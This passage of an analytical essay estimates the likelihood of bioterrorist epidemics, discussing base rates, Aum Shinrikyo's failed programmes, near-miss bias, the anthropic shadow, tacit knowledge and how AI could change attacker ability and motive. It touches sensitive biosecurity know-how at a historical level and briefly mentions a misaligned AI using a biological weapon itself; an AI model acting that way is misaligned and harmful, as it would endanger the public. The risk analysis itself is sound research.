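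Deaths per attack roughly followed a power law, in which attacks become rarer by the same factor, here about 24, each time the minimum death toll rises tenfold. JASON calculated that about one fatal attack in 35,000 should kill as many people as the attack on New York on 11 September 2001. That rate implies 0.26 attacks of that size among 9,101, or a 23% chance of at least one. A later analysis, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), put the chance at 11–35% and found that the result held up even with data that stopped in 1998. So an analyst who had never seen an attack that large could have said that one was quite possible.

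JASON calculated a chance of about 7% for the following decade, then listed reasons to distrust that figure. The calculation assumes a constant number of attacks a year, which they thought was probably false, although earlier work had found fairly little variation. Their more serious objection was that the smooth curve mixes several kinds of attack. If one kind is very deadly and so rare that it hasn't happened yet, as in JASON's example of a terrorist nuclear weapon, it would not show up in the data, and the curve could badly understate the chance of a catastrophe.

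An epidemic started by an attack looks like another example, because a contagious pathogen spreads to people who were nowhere near the attack. JASON raised the same doubt about bioterrorism, asking how anyone would know that the small attacks and the large one belong to the same distribution, and whether there were enough small ones to tell. It proposed collecting data on activity short of an attack, including hoaxes, statements of intent and purchases of restricted materials, and checking whether these correlate with failed attempts and small attacks.

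Counting attempts avoids extrapolating from poisonings to epidemics, but the count alone doesn't lower the upper limit on the yearly chance of an epidemic. None of Righetti's 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents over 32 years led to an epidemic, so the rule of three limits the chance of success to roughly 3/13 per attempt. At 13/32 attempts a year, the yearly limit is 3/13 × 13/32 = 3/32, or about 9%. Applying the rule of three directly to 32 years without an epidemic gives the same limit. To lower it, the count must be combined with separate evidence of how likely an attempt is to succeed, such as how far each plotter got.

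Attempts are much more useful for noticing a change than years without an attack, which could not reveal a tenfold rise in attempts as quickly. Thirteen attempts in 32 years is about 0.4 a year. If the true rate rose to four a year, and four cases came to light in a single year, that year's count would favour the higher rate by about 270 to one, if the cases were independent.

The absence of even small AI-enabled attacks is some evidence that AI has not made biological attacks more common. START's database has 28 biological attacks and attempts in 35 years, or 0.8 a year. If AI had raised that rate by 50% since the start of 2023, there should have been about 1.6 extra cases by now, and the chance of none would be about 20%. The lack of any publicly known case therefore favours "no effect" over a 50% increase by about five to one, compared with 1.03 to one from the absence of epidemics. The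 five-to-one figure assumes that investigators would discover the AI's role and make the case public within a few years, and both are doubtful. The lack of cases is also evidence mainly about poisoners, because many of START's recent cases involve toxins.

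## Testing the claim that we have been lucky

The claim that we have been lucky is testable only if it means that people made serious attempts, or laboratories had serious accidents, during the quiet years. It must also mean that in some of those cases, a small change that could easily have happened would have been enough to cause a disaster. A shift in the wind or an arrest a month later counts as a small change, but giving plotters a skill, a laboratory and an agent they never had does not.

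People also use "luck" in an untestable way when they credit it for every period without an attack, whether a plot failed or nobody tried. If they would say this whatever investigators found, they can't cite any finding as support. Taking each failed plot as proof that such plots always fail has the same problem.

### How much luck each estimate implies

We can quantify the testable version of the claim by multiplying an event's annual probability by the number of years, which gives the expected number of events. If the annual probability of an attack causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths were 3%, we would expect 0.75 such epidemics over the 25 years since the anthrax letters. If it were 0.1%, we would expect 0.025.

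Someone who believes the 3% figure should therefore be able to identify risks that add up to an expected 0.75 epidemics. Seven or eight attempts, each with a one in ten chance of causing an epidemic, would be enough, as would 75 attempts with a one in a hundred chance each. For someone who believes the 0.1% figure, a single attempt with a one in forty chance would be enough.

Part of the luck may be that some attempts were never made. For example, a capable group might have formed in 2009 but by chance didn't, leaving investigators nothing to find. But such luck can't easily explain a complete absence of attempts. If one serious attempt in ten starts an epidemic, 0.75 expected epidemics imply 7.5 expected attempts. Assuming attempts are independent, the chance of no epidemics would be about 47%, but the chance of no serious attempts would be only about 0.06%. A thorough search for attempts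 can therefore test the luck claim much better than a count of epidemics can.

Righetti counts 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents over 32 years, or about ten every 25 years. For ten cases to produce an expected 0.75 epidemics, each would need, on average, about a 7% chance of causing one. If there were also undiscovered cases, the required chance would be lower. Whether 7% is plausible depends on how close such people have come to causing an epidemic, and the best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo.

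### Aum Shinrikyo's two weapons programmes

By 1995 Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties there, and offices in Germany, Russia and the United States. The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive by a non-state group yet uncovered. The head of the biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse. He apparently decided to hasten it after the cult spent heavily on the 1990 parliamentary elections and won almost no votes.

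Japanese investigators concentrated on the cult's chemical weapons, because those had hurt people. Much of what outsiders know about its biological program comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed and corresponded with former cult leaders, some of them on death row.

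Between 1990 and 1993 the cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly released material that it hoped would spread botulinum toxin or anthrax. Its targets included two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. No one is known to have fallen ill. The cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Its production was crude and prone to contamination, and its equipment for spreading the material worked badly. Several members accidentally inhaled the material, and another fell into a vat of it and nearly drowned, but none became ill.

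The chemical programme did kill people. Cult members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) puts the combined death toll at 20, with thousands more ill. Sarin is a manufactured chemical that can't multiply inside a victim or spread as an infection, so neither attack was biological.

### A failure that was likely, or a narrow escape

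Many people take Aum as evidence that biological weapons are very hard to make. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, reasoned that if a group with so much money and dedication could not build one capable of mass casualties, the task may be far harder than many had claimed. His argument is supported by the number of separate faults in the program, which led Bleek to call its failure "over determined". Even if the cult had obtained a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and he thinks its crude methods would still have made few outsiders ill, if any. Asahara reached a similar conclusion, deciding that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

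Others think the cult spoiled its chances through avoidable mistakes, and Bleek thinks bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty. The chief biologist knew about viruses, but the cult was trying to grow bacteria. Senior members exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. The cult also shelved its programmes several times because of police activity, although Danzig and colleagues judged the police pursuit "remarkably lax". After one release in 1993, neighbours complained of a foul smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The cult therefore kept trying and had plenty of time to correct its mistakes.

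The sarin attacks also give this view some support, because they show that the same organisation could produce a lethal weapon. But Danzig attributed the difference to the difficulty of biology. He said that a properly trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", an example of tacit knowledge.

Whether Aum's biological programme was a near miss depends largely on how its mistakes were connected. Suppose a somewhat better group had an even chance of clearing each of the four hurdles that Bleek describes: getting a dangerous strain, growing it, avoiding exposure and spreading it. If the hurdles are independent, the chance of clearing all four is one in 16, or about 6%. But if one good bacteriologist would have solved the first three, only two things had to go right, and the chance rises to one in four. (The even chances are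 invented.)

With 10,000 members, the cult might well have recruited a bacteriologist. But Asahara relied on an inner circle, roughly a dozen of whom personally carried out the crimes, and a group that trusts so few people will often lack the specialist it needs. The absence of a bacteriologist therefore looks more like a result of secrecy than of chance, and other groups would face the same problem.

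On balance, Aum's biological programme doesn't look like a near miss. Members inhaled its product, or nearly drowned in it, without harm, which would not have happened if the group had been one small change away from success. Even complete success would not have started an epidemic, because botulinum toxin doesn't spread from person to person and anthrax seldom does. Aum therefore accounts for almost none of the danger that the 3% figure implies, however many people a competent attack might have killed. It does show that a wealthy group can want mass death and pursue it for years.

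The subway attack passes the test more easily. David Manheim told Transformer that the cult hadn't worked out where or how to release the sarin. According to the article, the attack could have killed hundreds, potentially thousands, if the cult had carried out its original plan. The cult had a working weapon and failed mainly at the last stage. But a near miss for a chemical massacre is weak evidence about epidemics.

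In a passage that CNAS (2011) quotes, Danzig and his co-authors compare the world's position to Russian roulette. They argue that many groups of this kind turn out to be harmless, but a few do not. They are mainly warning about the next group, and their argument doesn't require Aum to have come close to succeeding. They are right that one cult is a poor guide to all the others. Even if a third of such programmes succeeded, the first one studied would still have a two-in-three chance of failing.

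### Accidents as near misses

Accidents offer better candidates, although they bear on the chance of a human-caused epidemic and not directly on the chance of an attack. A biosecurity report from the Hoover Institution describes the death of Janet Parker, a British medical photographer who in 1978 became the last person to die of smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. World Health Organization inspectors had already told the laboratory that its conditions were unsafe. Nobody expected smallpox, so doctors first treated her for chickenpox.

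This accident already involved what Aum lacked, a dangerous agent that spreads from person to person. Small changes, such as a few more visitors before the correct diagnosis or an infected visitor who then travelled abroad, could have made the outbreak larger. But a vaccine existed, and health authorities had just eliminated smallpox from the rest of the world. To kill more than 10,000 people, the virus would have had to escape their control repeatedly. Parker's infection was therefore a near miss for a larger outbreak, but much less clearly one for an epidemic of that size.

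In 1979 a secret Soviet weapons facility accidentally released anthrax spores, killing 66 people by the Hoover report's count. The toll could have been higher with a different wind, but anthrax is unlikely to cause an epidemic. The 1977 influenza pandemic may be stronger evidence. If it began with a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident, as Righetti thinks probable, then people have already caused a pandemic. It is therefore easier to argue that we have been lucky with accidents than with attacks, although these events happened before the 25 years in question.

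### How people misread near misses

Even when a near miss is real, people tend to draw the wrong lesson from it. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) by asking people to assess the manager of an uncrewed space mission who had skipped safety checks because of time pressure. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings. In one, the mission went smoothly. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the mission.

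Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and more harshly after the failure. They treated the near miss as a success, even though it had revealed a flaw that the smooth mission had not.

In another of their experiments, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to keep driving. They learned that a severe storm was 95% likely and would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving on carried about a 38% risk of losing them. Half of the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, reports that three quarters of the people who knew about the earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

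Surviving several storms would be some reason for comfort if the 40% figure were only a guess, because it would be evidence that the figure was too high. Three safe crossings, for example, are about four times as likely if the risk is 5% per storm as if it is 40%. But the experimenters gave the 40% as a known risk, so earlier survival doesn't lower the rover's risk in the next storm.

Nobody knows the true success rate of biological attacks, so failures like Aum's are evidence that it is low. How strong that evidence is depends on why each attack failed. A plot that fails because the plotters have nothing dangerous is much more reassuring about similar plotters than one that fails because a working weapon leaks or a truck breaks down. Bleek adds that plotters learn from their failures. The lack of consequences emboldened Aum, and he warns that failed attacks may be signs of more successful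 ones to come.

The description of a near miss can also make people too cautious. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more careful when they saw it as one that almost did. Aum fits both descriptions because it hurt nobody with biological weapons but tried to use them on a parliament. Someone who has heard only one of these summaries will probably misjudge the risk. Near-miss bias is also not evidence that any particular quiet period contained near misses.

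### What carries over from nuclear crises

Scholars have argued for much longer about luck in nuclear crises. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that people overestimate how well leaders can control such crises, and that some ended without nuclear war partly because of luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the US Navy used small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him.

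Bruno Tertrais, a French security analyst, argues by contrast in *On the Brink—Really?* (2017) that the known nuclear close calls were less close than people think. He gives more credit to safeguards and to the caution of leaders.

It is hard to settle whether we have been lucky. In 1966, for example, the US military accidentally dropped four hydrogen bombs on Spain. According to the Hoover Institution report, two detonated on impact, but "luckily" had safeguards that prevented nuclear explosions. Engineers had installed those safeguards for exactly this kind of accident, so their success is evidence of good design. It would be evidence of luck only if the safeguards had come close to failing.

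The same question applies to biological attacks, but they differ from nuclear crises in three ways. In a crisis, a nuclear state already had working weapons and crews trained to use them, so one person's decision could have been enough to cause a disaster. Aum would have had to solve several problems first, starting with its lack of a dangerous agent. Historians can search the archives of a few known nuclear states for close calls, but nobody has a complete list of people who have tried to make biological weapons. The fear of retaliation that restrained nuclear leaders would also do little to restrain a cult that wanted an apocalypse.

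Biological near misses are more worrying than nuclear ones because, as the Hoover report points out, the effects of a self-reproducing weapon might spread far from the point of release, while the direct blast of a single bomb stays close to where it goes off. But evidence that the world was lucky in 1962 isn't evidence that it has been lucky with biological attacks.

### The anthropic shadow

Even a perfect search for near misses and disasters would be subject to an observer selection effect. Extinction-level events are under-represented in survivors' records, so estimates of their frequency based on those records will be too low. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, works out how this effect biases risk estimates for dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

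Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 10% chance of a particular catastrophe in a given century. The catastrophe strikes 100 planets and kills everyone on 90 of them. At the end of the century, 910 planets still have inhabitants, 900 that escaped the catastrophe and ten that survived it. Only ten of the 910, or about 1.1%, have a catastrophe in their records. If the inhabitants took that as the true frequency, they would underestimate the danger by a factor of about nine.

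If P is the true probability of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their records is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). This share is far below P when Q is close to zero and almost equal to P when Q is close to one. The same formula works for individuals if Q is the share of people who survive and the planets start with equal populations. The table keeps P at 10% and varies Q.

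| Share of people who survive the catastrophe | Share of all survivors with one in their records | How far this understates the true 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | By a factor of 9.1 |
| 50% | 5.3% | By a factor of 1.9 |
| 99% | 9.9% | By a factor of 1.009 |
| All but 100,000 of 8 billion | 10.0% | By a factor of 1.00001 |

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave almost everyone alive to record it. The effect is therefore negligible at either of the usual thresholds, 10,000 or 100,000 deaths, and the calculations for a run of quiet years need no correction for it. Even if one in a thousand epidemics above those thresholds killed everybody, we would underestimate their frequency by only about 0.1%.

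Later critics have questioned whether the shadow should change estimates even of extinction risk. Their argument resembles an older thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie, in which a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen shoots at a prisoner and they all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk of extinction has been low.

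Suppose one theory puts the risk of extinction at 10% per century and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of surviving ten centuries is 35% under the first theory and 99% under the second. If our survival counts as evidence, it favours the second theory by nearly three to one. It favours neither theory if we take survival for granted because nobody could have observed anything else.

Philosophers still disagree about how to treat such evidence. One proposed rule, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to theories under which more observers exist. In this example, it restores the ordinary three-to-one calculation and so cancels the shadow. In *Anthropically Blind* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, Christopher King argues that correcting for the shadow is inconsistent, because a person deciding in advance how to respond to the evidence would not choose that correction.

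Estimates of attack-caused epidemics don't depend on who is right. If the world had often been at risk of attacks capable of killing everyone, there would presumably also have been attacks that killed thousands or millions but left plenty of survivors to record them. No observer selection effect could hide such attacks, and none are known from recent decades.

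## Why attacks have been rare, and what each explanation implies for AI

Suppose two people both put the annual probability of a biological attack starting an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths at 0.2% (the figures here are invented). One thinks someone makes a serious attempt about every other year, with a 0.4% chance of success. The other thinks serious attempts happen only once in 200 years but have a 40% chance of success. If AI raised the chance of success to 40% for anyone who tried, the first person's estimate would rise a hundredfold, to about 20% a year, while the second person's would stay at 0.2%.

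Both of them assign the same probability to a year without an epidemic, so even a thousand such years wouldn't narrow their hundredfold disagreement about AI. To choose between them, we need to know why attacks have been rare.

Righetti's count of attempts, about 0.4 a year, fits the first person slightly better, if the attackers would have started an epidemic given the means. But an attempt can fail because the attacker lacks skill or because the police step in, and AI would affect these causes of failure differently.

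The main explanations for why biological attacks have been rare are that few people can carry one out, few want to, other weapons suit attackers better, and defences and policing stop some of those who try. All four can be partly true at once.

### How many people could do it

In her 2026 series on the subject, Olvera reports two estimates of how many people in the United States have the skills and resources to misuse a virus's genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 academics, while Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70 people. Both started with a large group of biologists and removed those who lacked the necessary skills or resources.

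| Step | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | About 100,000 academics and doctoral students | 400,000–700,000 people, including industry scientists and technicians |
| Equipment | 20–30% have access | 1 laboratory in 10 has it |
| Knowledge | About a third would work out the method from published papers | 1 person in 10 knows how to do a difficult late step |
| Working unnoticed | No reduction | 1 person in 100 could use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough |
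| Result | 6,000–10,000 | 40–70 |

Sharkey thought adding the private sector could raise his figure by another 1.5 to 3 times. According to Olvera, the two men disagreed mainly about how hard the late step is and whether colleagues would notice unexplained work. The second disagreement affects the estimates far more. Without his reduction for working unnoticed, Montague's estimate would be 4,000 to 7,000 people, which overlaps with Sharkey's range for academics alone.

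So supervision explains most of the hundredfold gap. An AI system that explained virology perfectly would not help its user get an unsupervised laboratory.

Montague's figure is probably also too low on his own assumptions, because he multiplied the three reductions as if they were independent. People who know how to do the difficult step are more likely than other biologists to work where the equipment is. If they all worked there, his total would be 400 to 700. Neither man estimated how many of these people would want to hurt anyone.

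### The argument about tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, thinks skill is the main obstacle and that people who worry about new technology keep underrating it. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In a podcast interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* (Hear This Idea), she recalls asking a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to talk her through the stages, and at each one he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, until he decided it wasn't so simple.

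Her best-documented case is also Soviet. One institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent a sample, with about 400 pages of instructions, to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there tried for two years to make the weapon and failed. Even after the designers came to work beside them, it took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains such failures by distinguishing several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to one person, who may not realise that an experiment works because of a habit of theirs. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team splits up. Some is part of how an organisation runs. She argues that written instructions leave out all of this knowledge, and that AI produces more written instructions. A user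 without training can't tell when the advice is wrong, and even flawless advice has to fit local equipment and conditions that the AI has never encountered.

The Soviet and American programmes are good evidence that even professionals need more than documents to make biological weapons. They are weaker evidence about how hard it would be to start an epidemic. Both countries wanted large quantities of military weapons, and they probably lost some years to requirements that someone trying to spread a contagious disease wouldn't have. Expertise with one agent also reportedly transfers poorly to another, which makes it risky to infer from anthrax that other agents would be easier or harder to work with.

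AI is also less like the 400 pages than she suggests. The staff at Stepnogorsk made progress once they could ask people who knew the answers. A chatbot that can suggest a cause from a photograph of a failed experiment is somewhere between a document and a visiting expert, and the two sides disagree about how close it comes to the expert.

Richard Moulange thinks it comes quite close. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the best AI models had outscored specialists on a virology troubleshooting test, and he took this to refute any claim that tacit knowledge would always be a barrier. He accepted that such a test doesn't measure hands-on skill, but complained that many security experts who still rely on the barrier had never heard of the result.

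Jasper Götting of SecureBio, the non-profit that created the test, questions the word "tacit". He suggested to Transformer that people use it for this knowledge because nobody can remember so many scattered facts without years of experience to connect them. A language model can store and connect those facts without that experience. On that view, much of what biologists learn at the bench can be put into words, but nobody had collected it in one place.

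Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND go further, arguing in a 2025 paper that analysts should stop presuming tacit knowledge is required at all (summarised in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, 2026). Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training and taught himself demanding chemical work from the internet to build a bomb. They consider this work more complex than routine laboratory work with animal viruses.

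Breivik's case shows how far a determined amateur can get by reading, trying and correcting mistakes, but it comes from chemistry. It doesn't address Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reason for treating biology as a special case, which is that living agents respond to small differences in their surroundings, some of which nobody can measure.

A case from physics that she describes in Hear This Idea shows why both sides have a point. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western laboratories couldn't match, and some Western scientists assumed the results were made up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the physicists visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts the trick. The sapphire hangs from a greased thread during the measurement, and the Soviets had greased the thread with oil from their own skin instead of animal grease.

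That trick can be described in one sentence, so an AI system could pass it on if somebody had written it down. But even after watching it done, the British scientists needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results. AI could plausibly shorten the search for such a trick, but it is much less clear that it could shorten the practice.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera sides mostly with the practitioners, who compare learning biology to an apprenticeship in plumbing or surgery. A reader who had worked with DNA called this "a slight exaggeration" in a comment and said basic technique is enough for most of the work. Even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to make such skills transferable eventually. If they are right, whether the barrier holds depends on progress in robotics as well as in chatbots.

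Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best argument from history is that people have been predicting the end of the skill barrier since the 1980s, first because of genetic engineering and DNA synthesis, later because of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Those failed predictions are a reason to discount the next one, but not heavily, because none of those technologies let people ask why an experiment had failed and get an answer.

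### Who gains the most from help

If lack of ability has kept attacks rare, the effect of AI depends on how close people already are to succeeding. Moulange and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, describe the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise. Someone with very little expertise will fail however much coaching they get, while a state laboratory hardly needs any. The same amount of help raises the chance of success most for people in the middle, where the curve is steepest.

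Moulange and colleagues argued in 2024 that trained individuals and moderately capable groups were in the steep middle of the curve. Moulange now thinks that company tests with PhD-level participants have broadly supported this, although the samples were small. Who falls in that part of the curve also depends on how difficult the task is. For an easy attack it would be novices, and for something nobody has ever made it might be only a state programme or a top academic laboratory.

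Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is much less worried than Moulange, but she agrees with him about who would benefit from AI first. She writes that experts are better placed than novices to interpret an AI system's answers, though they would still have to check them in the laboratory. Both versions of the ability explanation therefore imply that AI should increase the danger from trained people before the danger from amateurs.

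### Few people want to

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, as Transformer points out, and almost none of the recipients have attacked anyone. David Manheim's explanation is that most people don't want to commit terrorism, because "they're busy". Steph Batalis told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make a person want to use a biological weapon.

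The strength of this argument depends on how many of those biologists could have carried out an attack. If Sharkey's figure of 6,000 to 10,000 academics held for the 25 years since the anthrax letters, and none of them made a serious attempt, there were 150,000 to 250,000 person-years without one. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the attempt rate is then 12 to 20 per million able people per year. Montague's figure of 40 to 70 people gives at most 1,750 person-years, which raises the limit to at least 1,700 per million.

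The rarity of attacks by biologists is therefore good evidence of weak motive only if thousands of them are able to attack. If only a few dozen are able to, as Montague says, then 10,000 new PhDs a year are not proof that hardly anybody wants to attack.

The 25 years also begin just after the case that fits the argument worst. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax expert used his skills to kill people. Moulange, who mentions Ivins as an example of a highly capable individual, told 80,000 Hours that low intent shouldn't be mistaken for no intent. He also cited Senate testimony by Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, that classified records contain evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically. Outsiders can't check that evidence, and it's unclear from Moulange's account whether Alstott meant states or terrorists.

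Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, accepts that few people have both the ability and the motive to carry out an attack. He draws the opposite conclusion from the PhD argument because he thinks AI could give the ability to people who already have the motive. A person who finishes a doctorate has usually been patient for years and has a career to lose, so the low attempt rate among such people may be a poor guide to the rate among everyone else.

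An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10,000 people are able to carry out an attack, and each has a one in ten million chance of trying in a given year, compared with one in a million for a member of the general public. If AI makes another 10,000 members of the general public able to do so, the number of able people doubles, but the expected number of attempts by able people rises elevenfold, from 0.001 to 0.011 a year. If the newcomers are instead scientists with the same low rate as the first group, the expected number only doubles.

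Amodei's argument therefore holds only if AI helps people with little training. Moulange and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both expect AI to help trained people more, and the trial with novices found no significant benefit. These points weaken the argument for now, though they provide little evidence about newer models. Amodei also worries, separately, that AI would let experts do more damage than they could alone.

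In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he says he would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". If one in a million people able to carry out an attack attempted one each year, ten million newly able people would make about ten attempts a year, while 10,000 would make about one a century.

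If instead hardly anyone in the whole population wants to start an epidemic, making the task easier would change little. AI could still raise the risk by changing people's motives. Olvera suggests that large economic shifts might leave more people angry enough to consider such an attack. Moulange worries that a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might use a biological weapon itself. The scarcity of human attackers would offer no protection against that.

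### Other weapons serve attackers better

Olvera agrees with François Belloux that biological weapons are usually a bad choice for someone who wants to hurt others. She adds that an attacker can't time a virus, and that protecting one's own side would take a vaccination campaign, which is hard to hide. For almost any practical aim, she writes, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable.

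Some attackers seem to have reasoned this way. Binder found plotters who gave up on an unconventional weapon and planned a conventional attack instead. Brent and McKelvey use Breivik to show what an amateur can learn, but he put all that effort to learn into making a bomb.

Olvera applies the same reasoning to AI. AI can help a would-be attacker understand technical papers, plan and organise, but it helps just as much with bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Suppose a bomb takes one month to prepare and a biological weapon takes ten years. If AI halves both times, the bomb takes two weeks and the biological weapon takes five years. Anyone who preferred the bomb before should still prefer it. On this account, AI might well lead to more attacks overall without making biological ones a larger share of them.

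The argument fails if AI helps more with biology than with the alternatives. That is possible, because lack of knowledge probably accounts for more of the difficulty in biology, while a person can already learn to use a gun in an afternoon. If AI cut the ten years to six months and the month to two weeks, the biological weapon would take about 12 times as long as the bomb instead of 120 times. Most attackers would still choose the bomb, but a few who had rejected biology as hopeless might choose it instead.

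This explanation also works less well for people who want to kill on a scale that no bomb or gun can achieve. Aum Shinrikyo wanted an apocalypse, so its leader would hardly have minded that a virus can't be aimed. States don't always reason as Olvera expects either. The Soviet Union already had a huge nuclear arsenal, but according to Moulange it still produced very large quantities of smallpox for use in a major war with the United States.

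Olvera and Amodei both mention that pathogens that mainly affect people of a particular ancestry could make biological weapons more attractive. Olvera adds "if ever feasible", and the doubt is reasonable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls that when Russian propaganda accused the United States of building a weapon against Russians, Russian scientists objected that no gene makes a person Russian. She would worry more about a technology that made living agents behave predictably outside the laboratory. Either development would give attackers more control, so anyone who relies on this explanation should pay more attention to these developments than to whether chatbots give better laboratory advice.

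### Defences and policing stop some

Police and inspectors can set a weapons programme back without catching anyone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that in Iraq, in the Soviet Union and at Aum Shinrikyo, a coming inspection or police activity nearby could make people stop work, move equipment or destroy material. She thinks such interruptions harm biological programmes more than others, because living agents don't tolerate change well. Export controls can have a similar effect, because a programme that has to buy from many suppliers ends up with equipment that doesn't fit together and needs more experiments to make it work.

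Secrecy also makes people worse at the job. In Hear This Idea, she describes how covert programmes keep their scientists from talking to one another, so one may never learn that a colleague has already solved their problem. Managers also choose loyal people over competent ones. In South Africa's programme, for example, a dentist ran one of the facilities at one point.

Policing therefore causes some of what looks like a lack of ability. If attackers could hire openly and ask for advice, more of them would presumably succeed. This makes it hard to say how much each explanation contributes to the rarity of attacks. Weaker enforcement could also raise the risk, even if AI never improved again.

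There is much less public evidence that the authorities have stopped capable attackers. This may be because, as Moulange points out, only a few people inside governments would know about foiled attempts, but there would also be no public cases if there had been nothing to foil. Some of the defences also have obvious gaps. When Transformer surveyed them in early 2026, no US law required companies that make DNA to order to check what their customers were buying. Some companies did so voluntarily, but such partial checks can't explain much of why attacks have been rare.

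AI could strengthen or weaken this explanation. Moulange says Microsoft researchers have used AI design tools to expose weaknesses in the software that screens DNA orders, but he also proposes using AI to improve screening. People who ask a chatbot for help leave a record with the company that runs it, as the users in Anthropic's five cases did. Running a downloaded model on one's own computer leaves no such record.

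The number of people a plot needs may be more important. Wiblin remarked in the 80,000 Hours interview that people usually refuse when asked to help make a biological weapon. Anyone asked could also go to the police. Moulange is especially concerned about AI systems that complete tasks by themselves, because they could do work that would otherwise require a partner with different expertise. An attacker working alone would have no partner who could inform on the plot. But if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in teams, a lone attacker with an AI system would avoid the police and still fail.

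### Multiplying the factors

The explanations correspond to four numbers: the number of people a year who set out to kill on a large scale, the share of them who choose a biological weapon, the chance that they could make it work, and the chance that nobody stops them. Their product is the expected number of attack-caused epidemics a year, again with more than 10,000 deaths. When this expected number is small, it is almost the same as the annual probability of at least one such epidemic.

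The table starts with 50 such people a year, of whom one in a hundred chooses biology. That gives one attempt every two years, the rate used at the start of this section. All the figures are invented.

| Scenario | Choose biology | Could make it work | Not stopped | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 1% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI doubles ability | 1% | 2% | 40% | 0.4% |
| AI doubles ability, and easier success attracts more attempts | 3% | 2% | 40% | 1.2% |
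| AI doubles ability, and defences improve to match | 1% | 2% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Very strong defences, without AI | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Very strong defences, and AI doubles ability | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |

If the number of attempts stays constant, doubling ability doubles the risk under both weaker and very strong defences. The risk rises by 0.2 percentage points when defences are weaker, but by only 0.005 points when they are very strong. This smaller increase could shrink further if the people AI enables are careless amateurs, who are easier to catch than the experts before them.

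The largest increase in the table comes from attempts. If a better chance of success leads three times as many attackers to choose biology, the doubling in ability becomes a sixfold rise in risk. Moulange expects something like this from more autonomous AI, which he thinks would lead people to try things they wouldn't have bothered with before. The same effect can help defenders. If halving an attacker's chance of getting through also halved the number who chose biology, the risk would fall by three quarters.

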